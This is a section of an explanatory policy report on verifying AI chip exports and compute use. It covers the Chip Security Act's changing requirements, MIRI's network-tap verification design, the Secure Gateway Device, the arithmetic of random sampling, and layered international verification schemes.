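Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. Its central requirement has changed since then.

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification, followed by a study of further mechanisms |
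| Proposed amendment to the defense bill, August 2025 | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification, in place before export |
| House committee version, March 2026 | 1 year | Reliable verification of illegal diversion, as far as practicable |

The first row is based on CSIS, the second on the amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025), and the third on Rehman, who suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline.

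The second and third versions both call for techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. That effectively rules out waiting for new chips and favors firmware, server software and physical inspection. It would also exclude a flexHEG, which nobody could deploy by then.

Under the committee version, a company might not need new chip features. The permitted methods include facility inspections, company attestations (ordinary declarations, not cryptographic ones) and location signals from the chip. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of the permitted methods, chosen by the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this flexibility as an advantage for data centers without an internet connection, since they could rely on audits.

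The freedom also leaves room for cheating. Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random or at short notice. An owner who knows that inspectors come every January could borrow chips for the week to replace the missing ones. A signal from the chip avoids this problem because a landmark can send a challenge at any moment.

A clause in Huizenga's 2026 amendment states that the amendment is not an order to require a kill switch or geofence. The clause might reassure Nvidia's customers a little, but it would probably reassure a Chinese regulator less, because a later Congress could repeal it.

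In July 2026, China objected to the legislation as a whole, denouncing the plan to add three chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defense bill. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Congress was about to release the text of the defense bill, and both chambers still had to pass it.

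### Do objectors care how narrow a mechanism is?

Mechanisms with a narrow purpose have so far earned surprisingly little goodwill. A location check can't stop a chip, but the Chinese regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as one problem. That may be reasonable, because China can't read all the firmware in an Nvidia chip and doesn't hold the key that signs the updates. A promise that the chip only reports its location is therefore hard for China to check and easy for the manufacturer to break later.

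Nvidia distinguishes between features the user controls and features someone else controls. By that standard, an off-switch in silicon is unacceptable however simple it is, while an optional, open-source platform that only produces proofs might be acceptable. The requirement for neoclouds blurs this distinction because those customers won't be able to opt out.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the technology is complex and unproven does favor narrow mechanisms, since a flexHEG is far more complex than a location check. Chip makers that care mainly about cost, delay and legal risk would almost certainly prefer the location check, and Nvidia has in effect already chosen it.

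These objectors were not responding to a device that both sides would build, inspect and install in their own data centers. The Chip Security Act is an American law about American exports, and it gives China no view into American data centers and no role in the design. Britain and Norway agreed on a barrier because they designed it together from the start, and they were allies. How China would respond to a reciprocal offer is unknown. A location check would be the easier way to find out, if the United States let Chinese engineers read the check's firmware and take apart copies of the hardware.

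## Can a design combine fixed and programmable parts?

Rival states can inspect a simple device more easily than a complex one, but a simple device can't adapt to new rules. One solution is to have a fixed device in the data center collect evidence and a programmable computer analyze it later, so that only the computer has to change when the rules do.

The most detailed version is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published in June 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The system would monitor a data center's network cables instead of its chips, so it could work with existing hardware. Cankaya presents it as a draft for other researchers to criticize, and nobody has built the whole system.

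### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and the company declares that an approved model wrote the answer. The model runs on a pod of a few hundred chips. Every connection between the pod and the outside has a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves it. The tap receives a copy of everything that crosses the link, without knowing what any of it means.
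2. For each group of data packets, the tap computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The owner receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The owner stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about it. One entry states which hashes cover this answer and how the company produced it, including the model, the type of chip and the software versions.
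5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and this answer is among them.
6. The owner feeds the matching data into a small evaluation cluster. The cluster stands inside the owner's building and has no outside connection except monitored links.
7. Computers in the cluster check that the data produces the original hashes. Then they rerun the model on the customer's request and compare the result with the recorded answer, bit for bit.
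8. Screening software applies the current rules. It might check that the model is on an approved list and that the request wasn't for a forbidden use.
9. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree that nothing is wrong, the verifier learns that these hashes passed, and nothing about the contract.

The owner can't later invent a record that looks more innocent, because the verifier has held the hashes since the day of the request. An owner who can't supply matching data fails the check outright. If the rerun produces a different result, the owner may have made a false declaration, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, no verdict leaves the cluster and people have to investigate.

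### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya thinks rival states should mostly stop trying to build a processor that both can trust, because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. For example, researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. This leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change.

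The parts that both sides must trust are much simpler. A basic fiber splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light from one continues into both. It has no logic to tamper with, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The design also uses data diodes to keep some links one-way.

Every digital part belongs to one side, and the other side checks its output. The verifier might hide stolen data in the timing or color of its tap's light, so the owner's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back before it leaves. The verifier gets a copy of the converted signal to check that the owner hasn't altered the hashes.

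The evaluation cluster contains at least three computers, including one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data and must reach the same verdict. Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips that nobody can fully check, so each party uses a small trusted computer to control its AI chips. The small computer gives the chips the customer's request but withholds the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't fake a match.

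Aarne and Petrie's pair of guarantee processors works on a similar principle, but a disagreement between the two is less serious because it holds back a report, whereas on an enforcing platform it could lock the chips.

States would still need to trust each other's chip counts, because a government could build a data center that the verifier doesn't know about and that has no taps. A commenter raised this problem on the forum LessWrong, where Cankaya also posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Cankaya agreed that it is very important but left it outside the paper's scope.

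### Why it still counts as a platform

The taps stay the same, but the screening software can change whenever the parties agree. If the owner keeps its records, the software could also check work done in 2027 against a rule adopted in 2028. A guarantee processor that condenses its records as it runs couldn't recover the details it had thrown away.

As with flexHEG, a new rule can use only what the hardware captured. Taps at the edge of a pod record requests, answers and files, but miss the traffic between chips inside it. Checking training might require expanding the monitored area to enclose an entire cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster internal links, probably by sampling them at random.

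### Can anyone rerun the work exactly?

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On an AI chip, the order can depend on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Two runs of the same model can therefore give slightly different results even if nobody has tampered with either.

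An owner could hide messages in those differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a checker that tolerates the differences would leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits in each token, or word fragment, that a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full output could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

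The LessWrong discussion of exact reruns was fairly skeptical at first. One commenter argued that a single unpredictable component would stop a rerun from matching the original, and that any software update might introduce one. Companies would have to freeze all their software or keep retesting it. This would burden honest and forbidden work equally, so serious users would move to chips outside the system.

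*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that a trained model's outputs can usually be repeated exactly under fixed conditions. Cankaya ran a range of models on rented Nvidia chips with two common, unmodified programs. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same, except for some compressed models whose software let parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote a program that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, though so far only for a small model with 4 billion parameters.

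The commenter's worry about maintenance is still partly valid. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for repeatable AI answers that requires operators to fix exact software versions and turn off automatic tuning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many settings to record and warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match. But a company can still update its software if it records which version it used. Much of the burden then falls on the evaluation cluster, which must be able to run every old version that might appear in a sample.

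The commenter conceded the point about answering requests but said training was harder to check. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a checker can't simply pick one step and rerun it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) partly solves this for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In its tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rerunning all 2,100 steps gave exactly the same results. One test saved the model's state about every five steps, so a checker could start from there instead of from the beginning.

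The settings that made this possible lengthened each step by about 9% to 13%. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to losing $280 million to $390 million worth of chips at their release price. The tests didn't cover the largest training runs, which spread their work over many thousands of chips. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek already prefers repeatable methods because they make training more stable, so some developers may accept part of this slowdown anyway.

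A checker could also work without an exact match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves the data center. The better the prediction, the less information the owner can hide in the output.

### How much a random sample can miss

The formula for sampling finished devices, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies here, where *p* is the share of requests that break the rules and *n* is the number checked. The total number of requests hardly matters, so a bigger data center doesn't need a bigger sample to detect the same share of violations.

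In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. The table shows what the verifier would catch with 3,000 checks a day, assuming that a check always detects a violation if one is present.

| Forbidden requests | Chance of catching one in a day | Chance over 30 days at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million a day (0.1%) | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1.7 million a day (0.01%) | 26% | 99.99% |
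| 170,000 a day (0.001%) | 3% | 59% |
| A single request | 1 in 5.7 million | Does not apply |

As with compromised devices, sampling catches large-scale cheating, such as secretly running a banned model for weeks, but almost never a single request for help with a weapon.

The reruns need fairly little hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya calculates that about 3 high-end server processors could check 3,200 typical requests a day. Cankaya's figure for checking ten times as many requests, each far longer, is 275 processors, but it omits his own assumption that the processors run at 60% of full speed and should be about 460. Imitating an AI chip's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten, raising the range to about 30 to 4,600 processors, which is still small compared with 200,000 AI chips.

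Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation is correct and reveal nothing else about it. They could eventually replace the evaluation cluster, so the verifier's computers would never handle the owner's data. They are far too slow to cover every request, but covering a sample may be enough. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, these proofs don't yet reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding.

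#### False alarms

Two commenters doubted that the threat of detection would deter anyone if the checks often flagged innocent work. Cankaya would have AI systems read the sampled requests and judge whether their purpose is forbidden. If these systems wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, 3,000 checks a day would produce about 30 false alarms. If 0.1% of requests were real violations, the sample would contain about three, so roughly ten of every eleven flags would be false. A cheating state could then dismiss the correct flags as false alarms too.

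Cankaya's paper acknowledges the danger and calls for an agreed procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify one. This gap is probably the weakest part of the proposal. The problem is much smaller for rules with an exact test, such as whether a model is on the approved list.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The paper by Cankaya and colleagues gives a detailed design for the tap. Their Secure Gateway Device also removes hidden messages from the parts of a packet that ordinary users never see. For example, a computer that can choose between port numbers 5000 and 5001 for a connection can send one secret bit by its choice. The device overwrites such numbers with random ones. Either side could hide messages in the random numbers if it picked them alone, so both sides commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It also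 releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message.

The owner needs protection too, because the verifier might work out the data behind a hash by guessing. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, which makes guessing impractical.

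So far the device exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. In the paper's example, a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic in a similar way at 100 gigabits a second, so four of those could in principle handle the cluster's traffic. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne estimated $10 million to $100 million for a flexHEG that works with leading chips.

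Storage would cost more than the device. A year of traffic from that cluster would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, an estimate described in the source as pessimistic. Cankaya's overview sets a target for total cost of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, 1% is $34 million, so the drives alone could use up most of that.

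Some leaks would remain. An owner could fake hardware failures and encode information in their timing, but at normal failure rates this would leak only about one text message's worth of data a day. Radio signals and power lines are harder to control. Cankaya thinks filters and jammers could realistically hold such channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly 2 million words a day, so it would still be useful to someone who secretly ran a model inside the data center and wanted only its written answers.

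### A joint facility, or independent layers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a similar division of labor a year earlier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center that can analyze private data without revealing it. It forecasts that such a scheme could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

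The Oxford plan and the MIRI overview differ mainly in where the analysis takes place. With an evaluation cluster in every owner's building, no secrets have to leave, but the parties have many clusters to guard. A joint data center is easier to guard because there is only one. But owners would have to send their data to it, and a single breach could expose secrets from all of them.

The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts flaws in on-chip security features and recommends that states combine six largely independent layers of verification. One layer is security features in the AI chips, two are separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. The paper draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of a combined system.

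If each layer missed a given violation half the time, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. An undeclared data center might escape the first three layers together, because nobody would have attached monitoring devices and its chips might lack the security features. The other three layers would then miss it one time in eight. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer independently raised a false alarm in 5% of audits, at least one would do so in 26% of them.

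### What these designs gain and lose

| Design | Adaptability | Security | Mission creep | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI overview | New rules can cover old records | Each side checks the other's devices, but buildings need constant guarding | Stored traffic invites new uses | Fits existing chips, and secrets stay on site |
| Secure Gateway Device alone | Records traffic for any later check | No shared processor, but physical leaks remain | Low while it only records hashes | Cheap to add, with a short delay to traffic |
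| Oxford plan | New analysis is easy, new measurements are not | One site to guard, with more to lose | Depends on who controls the joint site | Owners must send out private data |
| Six layers | States can update each layer separately | A cheat has to beat several layers | Extends to monitoring staff | More intrusive overall |

Storage is the most serious mission-creep problem in the MIRI design. The owner might keep years of customers' conversations to answer challenges. Cankaya proposes that trusted computers check that both the owner and the verifier have signed any new screening program. This would protect the two sides from each other, but customers would have no veto. A government could order its own companies to search the archive for something that was legal when the customers wrote it.

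All four designs also give up most of the power to enforce rules. Cankaya assumes that states want to keep their cheating secret. A state that no longer cares about being discovered can cut the taps' cables and keep using every chip. A redesigned gateway could block data, since it sits in the path of the traffic, but the chips behind it would keep running.

A state could regain some enforcement by adding offline licenses that the issuer renews only after a clean audit. The chip would need only a fixed counter and an off-switch. But the issuer can then shut down a data center, and many owners would accept a verification system only because it lacks that power.

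### Which mechanism should come first?

Most plans begin with locating the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verifying AI agreements starts with tracking where chips are, then moves on to checking that they aren't doing large-scale training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among what states could verify now or soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chip registries together with licenses and limits on training, but concede that mechanisms that modify hardware are the least ready.

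This order makes sense because the later steps depend on the first. If a registry misses 10% of a country's chips, that 10% goes unmonitored even with perfect taps on all the others. Several parts of an early mechanism would also remain useful.

| Early component | Use for network taps | Use for a platform on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Shows which data centers need taps | Shows which chips should report |
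| Signing key in each chip | Little | Identifies the chip, if the key is well protected |
| Landmark servers | Little | Could serve a location module |
| License counter and off-switch | Could enforce the results of audits | Could enforce rules and updates |
| Trained inspectors | Can check cables and splitters | Can check enclosures |

Early mechanisms could also lock in a weaker design. If lawmakers decide that a firmware location check has solved the problem, chip makers will have little reason to pay for secure enclosures. Chips sold with the weaker design would then stay useful for years after a better one appeared. Taps carry less of this risk because states can replace them without replacing the chips.

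Whether an early step builds trust depends on who has to accept it. The dispute over the H20 suggests that a check the United States imposes alone could make later talks harder. A small reciprocal trial would be a better start. Cankaya and colleagues say a demonstration of their gateway needs only a server running a model, the gateway device and a verification server. Two governments could run that demonstration while chip makers add location checks.

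One LessWrong commenter suggests a cruder intermediate step that uses data cloud companies already collect, which can help distinguish training from answering requests. A result of "potentially training" would not prove anything, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

Starting with licenses is riskier. Until taps or something like them provide evidence that both sides accept, an issuer would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering to decide whose chips to stop, and the owner would have no agreed way to prove the issuer wrong.
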